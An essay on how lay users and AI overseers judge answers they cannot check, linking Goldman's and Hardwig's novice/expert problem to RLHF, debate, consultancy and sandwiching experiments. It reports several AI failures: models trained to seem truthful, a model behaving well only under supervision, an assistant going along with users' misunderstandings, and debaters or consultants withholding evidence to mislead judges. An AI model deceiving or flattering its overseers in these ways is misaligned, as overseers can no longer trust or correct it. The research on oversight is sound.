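# The lay user's predicament as a model of human oversight of superhuman AI

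## Why supervising a more capable AI resembles choosing between experts

Many people now take medical, legal and technical advice from AI systems that know more about the subject than they do. A lay user is someone who relies on an AI's answer without the expertise to check it. An overseer rates, approves or corrects an AI's work in order to train or supervise it. As the systems improve, overseers also end up judging answers they cannot check. Philosophers have long studied a similar problem, the choice a novice faces when experts disagree. More recently, AI researchers have run experiments in which non-experts judge sources that know more or reason better than they do.

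A patient who takes a tablet for high blood pressure wants to add an over-the-counter painkiller for a bad back, so she asks two chatbots whether the combination is safe. One answer is that it is fine at normal doses. The other is that it can damage the kidneys and that she should choose a different painkiller. Both answers are fluent and give reasons in terms she half understands. A paid rater at an AI company, who has no training in pharmacology either, is shown the same question and the same two answers and must mark the better one. Both the patient and the rater need to know which answer is right, and neither can work it out by reasoning alone.

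### How human judgement enters AI training

The rater's choice matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters score or rank a model's answers, and the developer uses those ratings to train a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. The reward model's scores then train the first model on far more answers than people could read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is, if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. Raters may also misunderstand what an AI did, which *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* treats as a central cause of unreliable feedback on complex tasks.

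Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people accurately supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems are more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) considers systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Hiring specialists as raters helps only to a degree. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* starts from the observation that even the best human experts know only one narrow area. A cardiologist may be able to rule out one option on a hard case without being able to say which of the others is right, and outside cardiology she is a novice too.

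One proposed method of supervision is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is correct. Since each side wins by exposing the other's mistakes, neither should succeed with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

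Consultancy is the baseline for debate. One AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question the AI. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems and assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert hears from only one knowledgeable source that may be arguing for a falsehood.

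### Hardwig on lay trust

The patient's difficulty already appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers now discuss the version in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), written partly in answer to the philosopher John Hardwig. Goldman asks whether novices can make justified judgements about the credibility of rival experts while remaining novices, and he calls this the novice/2-expert problem.

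Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with how little evidence anyone has for most of what they believe. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor, but he has evidence for neither. To explain how such beliefs can still be rational, he supposes that person A has evidence for a proposition, while person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B may then rationally believe the proposition too. B's reasons are odd, though, because they bear on whether A knows what he is talking about and don't strengthen the case for the proposition itself.

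A layman may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, assess the expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig concludes that a rational layman sometimes ought not to think for himself. He can raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. Asking other doctors about his doctor doesn't make him independent, because he then relies on them too. Hardwig allows one important exception, which concerns motives. A layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome.

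All of this assumes that the experts agree. Hardwig grants that when they disagree, the layman has no method for deciding between them, and must either suspend belief or choose on grounds that are admittedly not rational. A footnote calls the case of a patient with conflicting medical opinions an "often excruciating practical problem". Hardwig's only firm advice there is that the patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his condition.

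In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig described lay trust in experts first as "at least partially" blind and then simply as blind. Goldman takes the word seriously. A layperson who trusts blindly might still gain knowledge by happening to trust the right person, but seems to have no rational justification for trusting that person, and so none for preferring one expert to a rival.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

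Goldman thinks that novices can sometimes do better. His novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. That rules out the method by which scientists size up their colleagues, which is to compare a colleague's answers with their own. The novice has to look elsewhere, and Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's
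- agreement from additional experts on one side or the other
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including those that stand behind degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias in the experts
- the experts' past track records

Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

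Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, but a novice needs some way to know that an expert's past answers were right. He addresses this by distinguishing esoteric from exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one the novice can check. For the patient, the claim that the painkiller reduces blood flow through the kidney is esoteric, while the claim that the leaflet in the box warns against the combination is exoteric. A statement can also change from one kind to the other. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether it was correct, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have information or methods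 that the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. The patient seldom has such a record for a chatbot on her sort of question, and building one by following its advice could damage her kidneys.

Agreement looks easier to come by, since she can always ask a third chatbot. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why this may be worth nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that the combination is safe, X the event that the first source endorses H, and Y the event that a further source endorses it too. The two endorsements together should move the patient towards H in proportion to

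P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction is the weight of the first endorsement, and the second is what the further one adds. Suppose the further source agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether or not H is true. The second fraction is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the extra endorsement adds nothing. The same holds for any other rate of agreement that does not depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. His example is a guru with slavish followers, but chatbots that have learned from much the same text could come close to it, at least on questions where that text is wrong.

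### Judging by the arguments

That leaves the arguments, which the patient and the rater have in front of them. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and that they support it. Novices can rarely do this, because many of the premises are esoteric and so is the question of how strongly they support the conclusion, which the opposing expert will usually dispute.

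In indirect argumentative justification, the listener notices how an expert argues, infers that she has more expertise than her opponent, and infers from this that her conclusion is more likely to be true. The observable sign that Goldman proposes is dialectical superiority, which an expert shows when she produces an apparent rebuttal to whatever evidence her opponent offers, while her own evidence goes unrebutted. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman holds that the pattern is still a reasonable, though not conclusive, indicator that she has more information or a better method. He disagrees with Hardwig here, because he thinks a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for her conclusion may still have his own reasons for thinking that her reasons are better than her rival's.

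The patient cannot yet see any such pattern in the two chatbot answers, because neither responds to the other. She would have to put each chatbot's points to the other and read the replies.

Goldman is wary of the more superficial signs of expertise. A quick, smooth reply may suggest that an expert had already thought through the objection, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have a similar polish that does not come from expertise. He therefore calls the use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter", and in a footnote cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for demeanour itself. RLHF comes uncomfortably close to being such a market, because it trains models to answer in whatever manner raters find convincing.

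### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them, but argues that using them well takes the expertise that novices lack. Dialectical superiority distinguishes people who know an issue from people who have barely encountered it, and skilled arguers from clumsy ones, but not a climate scientist from a well-briefed industry spokesman. He writes that prepared debaters should "outshine genuine experts every single time" unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

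Levy finds the other criteria no more useful. Counting the experts on each side requires knowing how independently they reached their views, and scientists properly defer to one another in ways that differ between fields. Track records are also hard to interpret. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Most disputes have financial interests on both sides, and it takes knowledge of the field to see which of them distort results. Levy compares the novice who picks a winner to an expert who makes pronouncements outside her own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are unreliable, and the novice has even less training. He concludes that in practice people can use the criteria to extend trust they already have, say from a university to its professors, but not to check whether that trust was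 well placed to begin with.

Grundmann's *Experts*, a handbook chapter with the same main title as Goldman's paper, reaches a similar conclusion about dialectical performance with a shorter argument. Laypeople can judge whether someone raises objections and answers them quickly, but a quack may do that too. A quack would fail a test of whether the objections are good and the answers correct, but laypeople can't apply that test. Grundmann recommends that they rely on consensus among scientists instead. The patient with two chatbots would then need to find out what that consensus is, and she may well ask a chatbot.

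### A reply on Goldman's behalf

Part of the reply is that Levy has in mind long-running public disputes, some of which interested parties prolong on purpose. He notes that disputes tend not to persist when outsiders can easily read the record, so his examples are among the hardest cases. A question about two common drugs usually has an answer that any pharmacist would give. In that case, one of the patient's chatbots is mistaken, and a competent opponent would have a definite error to point to.

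Levy also concedes, in a footnote, that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one. The judge can build on whatever the two sides agree about. If both chatbots agree that the painkiller affects the kidneys, and differ only over the dose at which this matters, the patient has a much smaller question to settle than the one she began with. Much work on scalable oversight relies on the same idea. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* mentions the hope that verification is generally easier than generation.

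The most important part of the reply is that AI debaters can be equally polished. Levy's prediction, which makes an exception for experts who can also debate, is about mismatched opponents. Michael and colleagues define debate as a contest between equally capable debaters, and a developer can meet that condition by putting the same model on both sides. The true answer and the false one then have equally skilled defenders. If one side still leaves points unanswered, the most likely explanation is that it had no answer to them.

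Goldman's argument changes when the debaters are equally skilled. He infers greater expertise from a better performance, and a better chance of being right from greater expertise. When neither debater has greater expertise, the judge has to infer the answer directly from the performance. That inference is reliable only if, as Irving assumes, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a falsehood is easy to defend and tedious to refute, the judge can be misled even though the debaters are equally skilled.

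Debate of this kind is also close to the remedy Levy recommends. He would redesign novices' surroundings so that signs of trustworthiness correspond more closely to reliability, rather than train novices to pick experts. A contest between matched opponents is meant to do this for one sign, the unanswered argument. Experimenters can measure whether it succeeds by using questions whose answers they already know, but argument alone will not settle the matter. The reply is strong for overseers, who can arrange such a contest. It does much less for the patient, because she is comparing two products of unequal fluency and has nobody to match them for her.

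### Three roles compared

In the experiments, people act as judges, a third position that is similar to the patient's and the rater's but not quite the same as either. The judge's row in the table follows the set-up of Michael and colleagues, whose debates were about short stories the judge had not read.

| Role | Can see | Can ask | Can check | If they err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user | The answers, with any reasons and links in them | The same chatbot, another one, a doctor or pharmacist | Exoteric points such as the leaflet's warnings; sometimes the outcome, later | The user bears the harm and may never learn its cause |
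| Overseer | The question and the answers to rate | Whoever the employer makes available | Whatever time and reference works allow | The reward model learns the error, and training can pass it on to many users |
| Judge | The question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, short quotations from the story | Both debaters, between rounds | That each quotation is word for word | The judge's score drops, and the judge then learns the right answer |

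The judge's position is in several ways the easiest. Judges know that exactly one of the two answers is correct, whereas both of the patient's chatbots may be wrong. They also know that one of the debaters is defending a falsehood, so they are on their guard from the start, which a person asking about a painkiller may not be. And they find out after every debate whether they were right. Michael and colleagues provided this feedback to help judges improve, and they note that a working system of AI debate might not be able to offer it. The lay user, however, can decline to choose, leave the painkiller in the box and ring a pharmacist, a freedom that the others lack or have only in part.

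### Debate experiments as a test of Goldman's first source

Despite these differences, a debate experiment isolates the first item on Goldman's list, the arguments of the contending experts, better than ordinary life does. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities until the debate was over, so judges had no credentials or personal track records to consider. Judges also had no other experts whose agreement they could count, and they couldn't use bias to choose between the debaters, because both wanted to win. Since the stories were fiction, judges could hardly rely on what they already knew, which puts them in the position of a novice with no usable opinions.

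Consultancy leaves the judge in roughly the same position as Hardwig's layman. He can raise objections, but only the expert he is trying to assess can answer them. The gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore measures how much a rival expert helps a novice. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were human.

A result like this supports Goldman less directly than it might seem to, because the judges saw verified quotations from the story, and a well-chosen quotation can settle a question. A judge who reads and understands the decisive sentence has what Goldman calls direct justification, and doesn't need to infer the answer from who argued better. A harder test of indirect justification would be a case where the judge can read all the evidence but can't understand it, as might happen to a patient reading a full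 pharmacology paper.

### Whether an AI counts as an expert

An expert, in Goldman's strong sense, has extensive knowledge (meaning true belief) in a domain and the skills to apply it successfully to new questions. An AI system that reliably answers new questions in a field seems to meet the skill requirement, but it is less clear whether it meets the belief requirement. According to Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), some accounts, including Goldman's later work, require an epistemic authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Functional accounts require only that it be in a superior position to provide reliable knowledge, and Lange thinks that some AI systems already are. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also takes a functional view. It leaves open whether AI systems can form justified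 beliefs and examines how they affect the people who rely on them.

Others resist the comparison with experts altogether. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) treats expertise as something that people acquire through practice and the recognition of others, and denies that solving problems makes an AI system an expert. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model cannot internally test or withdraw a claim, and so can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it. In Grundmann's example, Max knows no advanced mathematics but can get any answer at once from a friend who is a famous mathematician. Max is plainly no expert, however often he is right. A system that only repeated what experts had written would be in Max's position, but the example does not apply to a system that solves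 problems nobody had solved before.

The novice's problem depends little on whether chatbots believe what they write. Goldman uses "two experts" as shorthand for two putative experts, since the novice doesn't know whether either really is one. Two chatbots that give incompatible answers about a painkiller fit that description.

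## Non-experts supervising a model that knows more than they do

An experiment on oversight needs someone who knows the right answer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI fooled the overseer. This makes it hard to practise supervising an AI that surpasses every expert. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested a workaround in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). A model that outperforms one group of people may still fall short of another, so the first group can supervise it and the second can judge how well they did. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

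### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had processed far more text about illness than the people who answer medical questions on Reddit, and she thought it could probably give better advice than they do. But its training had only taught it to continue text, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. People who understood less about illness than GPT-3 would have to get its best advice out of it and find a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

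She wanted tasks like this one, where no simple formula can score an answer. That ruled out the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It may play moves that top players would not recognise as good, but the rules of Go determine who won, so its training needs no human judgement. She also suggested having people who can't program supervise a coding model, and having people who know only one of two languages supervise a translation model. These supervisors might use other models to explain technical terms, or split a question among many people, to try to match the judgements of programmers or bilingual speakers.

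The non-experts in such an experiment are in the position every expert would be in if a model surpassed them all. Cotra argued that if a method worked in several fields and for overseers of varying ability, there would be no particular reason for it to stop working just as models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic later set out the roles of the three parties. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of what the task requires but doesn't reliably use it. The experts can do the task themselves, but they stay out of the experiment until the non-experts are satisfied with the result. Until then, the non-experts also can't consult anything the experts have written, which in Cotra's example rules out the medical literature. Someone overseeing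 a model that surpasses all experts will have nobody to ask, so a method that depends on expert help would be useless to them. The experts mark the result at the end only to show the researchers whether the method worked.

If it did not, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. They hope to find one that works the first time on a new task, without any marking. But repeating the experiment lets some of the experts' knowledge into the method, because the researchers keep whatever the experts marked highly. Experts who can do the marking also become harder to find as models improve, especially for tasks that combine several specialisms, which are the focus of *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

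### Objections at the time

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Cotra's post that the most likely failure was a system that looked good to its human supervisors without being good. A project that measured its success by human approval could not detect this failure. He thought such projects would be useless at best and might do harm, because their results would impress investors and engineers for the same reason they impressed the raters. He liked sandwiching because it addressed this problem, provided that the experts took no part in the training. But he thought there was an 80% chance that, without major conceptual progress, nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carried over between fields.

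Wentworth's reason was that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from a contract, though she does. He expected the two to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contracts.

Cotra agreed that the experts had to stay out of the training, and said she should have stressed it more. She thought that attempts at sandwiching could themselves produce the conceptual progress, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know whether the problem was easy or very hard. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, suggested that the business owner might do as well as an expert if she could study the relevant law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary life, but many copies of an AI system might substitute for the year of study. Cotra illustrated this with a search for a house, in which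 one helper looks at safety in one neighbourhood, another looks at prices there, and others combine the reports until somebody can choose. The question of whether two drugs are safe together may not divide up as easily, because the answer depends on how several effects interact.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, had commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned that nobody could locate GPT-3's medical knowledge inside the model or make the model apply it. He had more hope for research that looked for this knowledge inside the model than for research that trained the model from outside. Hubinger also ranked research on the inner workings of language models first. Cotra thought there was room for both kinds of research. She had emphasised human judgement because the problem was concrete and progress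 on it was easy to recognise.

Yudkowsky did see a use for sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that didn't fool easily fooled people, then have people who were harder to fool check whether they had succeeded. He added that they mustn't try too many times or use too capable a system. A method might also work only while the AI couldn't model human psychology in detail, or only in the kinds of situations where the researchers had developed it. He wanted them to report such conditions along with any success. Cotra summed up his view as "cautious relative optimism", and he accepted the description.

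Hubinger feared that researchers would spend their time on engineering specific to a field such as medicine and learn little about alignment. He preferred to have them try to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that this would encourage them to correct mistakes that people can easily spot, whereas she wanted them to work on cases where the model was better than its supervisors. Hubinger agreed this was a good point, though he still worried about the engineering.

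Cotra's post also discussed a model that behaves well in training because it is supervised, and does harm later. She admitted that her projects did not target this danger. She expected milder forms of it to appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them.

### The 2022 experiment

A reviewer of Cotra's post looked for sandwiching experiments about twenty months later and found few. Anthropic published one in November 2022 that relaxed Cotra's design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

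The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and many of the questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole story.

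The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. Five people worked on each set of questions, answering 100 with the assistant and then another 100 without it. They could ask it anything and press a button to clear its memory of the conversation. After each question they said how confident they were and then saw the correct answer.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
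|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The combined votes gave more weight to confident answers. The model alone did best when it wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a reward model chose which version to use. The "experts" on QuALITY are people who had time to read the story.

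The pairs did much better than either the people or the model alone, but the figures leave out one participant from each group of five. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model ever did, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. Anthropic acknowledged that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. The study also departed from the design by revealing the answers, which let participants find out which of their strategies worked. They seem to have learned little from this, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

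On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and then searched the story for them. This made the assistant's claims exoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that participants could check them for themselves. On MMLU, they had no text to search, so they asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the question as a whole. To see whether the assistant's answers agreed, they also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

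Participants also found that the assistant gave way too easily. It adjusted when they corrected a real mistake, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. Anthropic had also warned them of the opposite fault, that within a conversation the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself and would fit later answers to an earlier mistake. Its agreement with a user or with its own earlier answers was therefore poor evidence that an answer was correct.

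Clearing the assistant's memory was meant to help with this, but one participant did so repeatedly and still got the wrong answer. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The assistant's replies in separate conversations ruled out the laissez-faire and authoritarian styles, so the participant chose the democratic one. The correct answer was authoritarian. Asking the same model again is much like consulting another of the guru's followers in Goldman's example, since the new answer may repeat the error for the same reason. There was a small clue in this case, because one reply put democratic leadership first while another put a "participative" style ahead of it.

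With the assistant, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was wrong on about 16 of them. On QuALITY, where they could check the assistant against the story, average confidence with the assistant was 75% and accuracy was 77%. The patient with two chatbots is closer to the MMLU participants, because she has no text containing the answer to check the chatbots against.

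Anthropic presented this as a proof of concept and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use or for supervising more capable models. It also noted that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had effectively received some training on the task. Overseers will most need help with tasks that are less like a model's training.

### A later reanalysis

The scores come from a 2022 model, and later work also casts doubt on what produced them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. A replication showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

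A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. She scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%. If she instead accepts the model's answer wherever she would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. These match the scores people achieved without and with the model, though the strategy involves no evaluation of the model's answers. The match doesn't prove that people used the strategy. The model may have done worse on the questions people found hard, and long conversations may have been more common on difficult questions. But the result no longer shows that questioning the model helped, and the strategy no longer improves on the model's answers alone once the model knows everything the person does.

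Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would matter less. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they received the questioning strategies from the 2022 study as advice. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation with the model to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answers.

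They did catch some errors. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the correct answer this time. But the overall score implies that they were wrong on about 100 questions that the model had got right. An overseer who can sometimes spot a mistake may still make the result worse by seeing mistakes that aren't there. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that their results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general.

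### Artificial sandwiching

In July 2022 Bowman estimated that an experiment with human participants usually took several weeks to set up at a useful scale, and that even a simple task would take each participant tens of minutes per question. He proposed a faster alternative called artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model plays the non-expert. Once the basic set-up worked, researchers could try a new method in a few hours. They could also use any task too hard for the weaker model, even if most people would find it easy.

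In one of Bowman's examples of artificial sandwiching, a model that could take in only a short text had to question another model that had read a long one. The researchers would know the answer and could see whether the questioning helped. Bowman still gave priority to experiments with people, since artificial sandwiching offers no practice in working with them. It also can't show how well people would do unless the weaker models make mistakes similar to theirs, which needs separate evidence.

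Using two models that differ only in ability creates another problem. The weaker one does best by asking the stronger for the answer and accepting it, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers therefore have to give the stronger model some reason to mislead. Debate already provides one, and Bowman's first example was a small model judging a debate between two larger ones on exam questions. One reader of his proposal objected that debate leaves out how to get an AI to learn what its supervisor wants, which was the problem that had made sandwiching interesting. The reader suggested giving the small model a goal that the large one could discover only by interacting with it.

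## Judging debates about a text the judge cannot read

Most adults can answer questions about a short science-fiction story once they have read it. If they haven't, they have to rely on people who have, and those people may misreport it. Researchers can therefore easily turn almost anyone into a novice by withholding the story, and several groups have done this to test debate.

### The hidden-passage design

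The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the collection of stories that Anthropic also used in 2022. Writers read a whole text and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Five people then tried each question with 45 seconds to search the text, and others answered with no time limit. A question counted as hard, and earned its writer a bonus, if most of the timed readers got it wrong. About half of the questions were hard, and groups of three untimed readers, answering by vote, got 89% of those right.

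Michael and colleagues turned such questions into debates as follows:

1. The researchers choose a hard question and keep two options, the right one and the wrong one that unhurried readers most often named as the best distractor.
2. Each option goes to a debater who has read the story. The judge sees only the question and the options, and usually starts close to 50% on each.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation. The interface highlights a quotation in yellow if it matches the story word for word.
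4. The judge reads the two statements together, says how probable each answer now is, and can put questions to either side.
5. The debaters reply in turn, and this continues until the judge decides to stop.

A consultant gets twice the space. The judge's score in both debate and consultancy is

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Before any deduction for length, 90% on the right answer scores −0.15 and 90% on the wrong one scores −3.32. Judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe, and confident mistakes cost them a lot.

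### Short arguments did not help

Two earlier experiments used the same collection but let judges look at the story briefly. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers were hired to argue for different answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong. The judges, 194 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and saw the story alone, with the excerpts, or with both the excerpts and the arguments.

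Excerpts improved accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half the total, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with excerpts, and 72% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore had other writers rebut each argument. They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% with only the story and excerpts. The difference was not statistically significant,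 but there was no sign that the debates helped.

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their results were better. Judges who can skim the story may learn more from that than from the debaters. A writer who will face only one rebuttal is under less pressure to be truthful than a debater who may face another round. The earlier judges also could not ask questions. The new design changed all of these at once, so the results can't show which mattered.

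### Debates between people

Nineteen people took part in the 2023 study as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and most of the rest were members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debaters' ratings of the answer key suggested that even someone who knew the story would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrong.

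Debate helped mostly by making judges less likely to accept a wrong answer. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time (the judge's false positive rate), while the wrong answer won 16% of debates. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The gap between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through, when the mix of participants had changed, though the result narrowly held when they controlled for who was judging. The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge could have scored −1 by answering 50% at the start. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right only 88% of the time.

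Michael and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict, about two dozen in each condition, and noted one or more causes for each. In 46% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29% the other debater had exploited a mistaken intuition of the judge's. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after a change of mind, before anyone could reply. The main cause in consultancy, found in 52% of failures, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who had every reason to withhold it.

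When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text as people did, and it often repeated itself. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They therefore had less need of an opponent to expose the deception.

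### One question, two procedures

Michael and colleagues printed several transcripts about a spy story, *The Cool War*. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells ammunition to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

The first debater quoted a passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans, who claim that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This was strong evidence for the wrong answer, and the judge moved to 70% for it. The first debater replied that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and that his opponent had shown only that the arms sale took place. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer, but asked how buying arms amounted to being framed. The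 first debater then quoted the decisive line, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car, and pointed out that this happens after the conversation his opponent kept quoting. The judge ended at 99% for the right answer.

In the consultancy, which had a different judge, the consultant argued for the wrong answer. He quoted the line about disturbances near the United States and kept returning to it. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest, but said it would be hard to make a convincing case from it. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. By then the consultant had copied out a sentence in which Pashkov pockets an invoice, but he never revealed where the invoice ended up. After eleven speeches from the consultant,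 the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

The researchers chose this pair because it shows the contrast well, so it is not typical, but it does show what the opponent contributed. Neither judge knew there was a stolen car, so the second judge, who could ask any question, didn't know to ask about it. The first judge had an opponent with a reason to bring it up.

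### Debates between language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), all the debaters were language models. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round, and software again checked the quotations against the story. In the main test, 21 people judged 47 questions by debate or consultancy, giving 953 verdicts. Unlike the judges in the 2023 study, they received no feedback after their initial training.

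| Study | Debaters | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |

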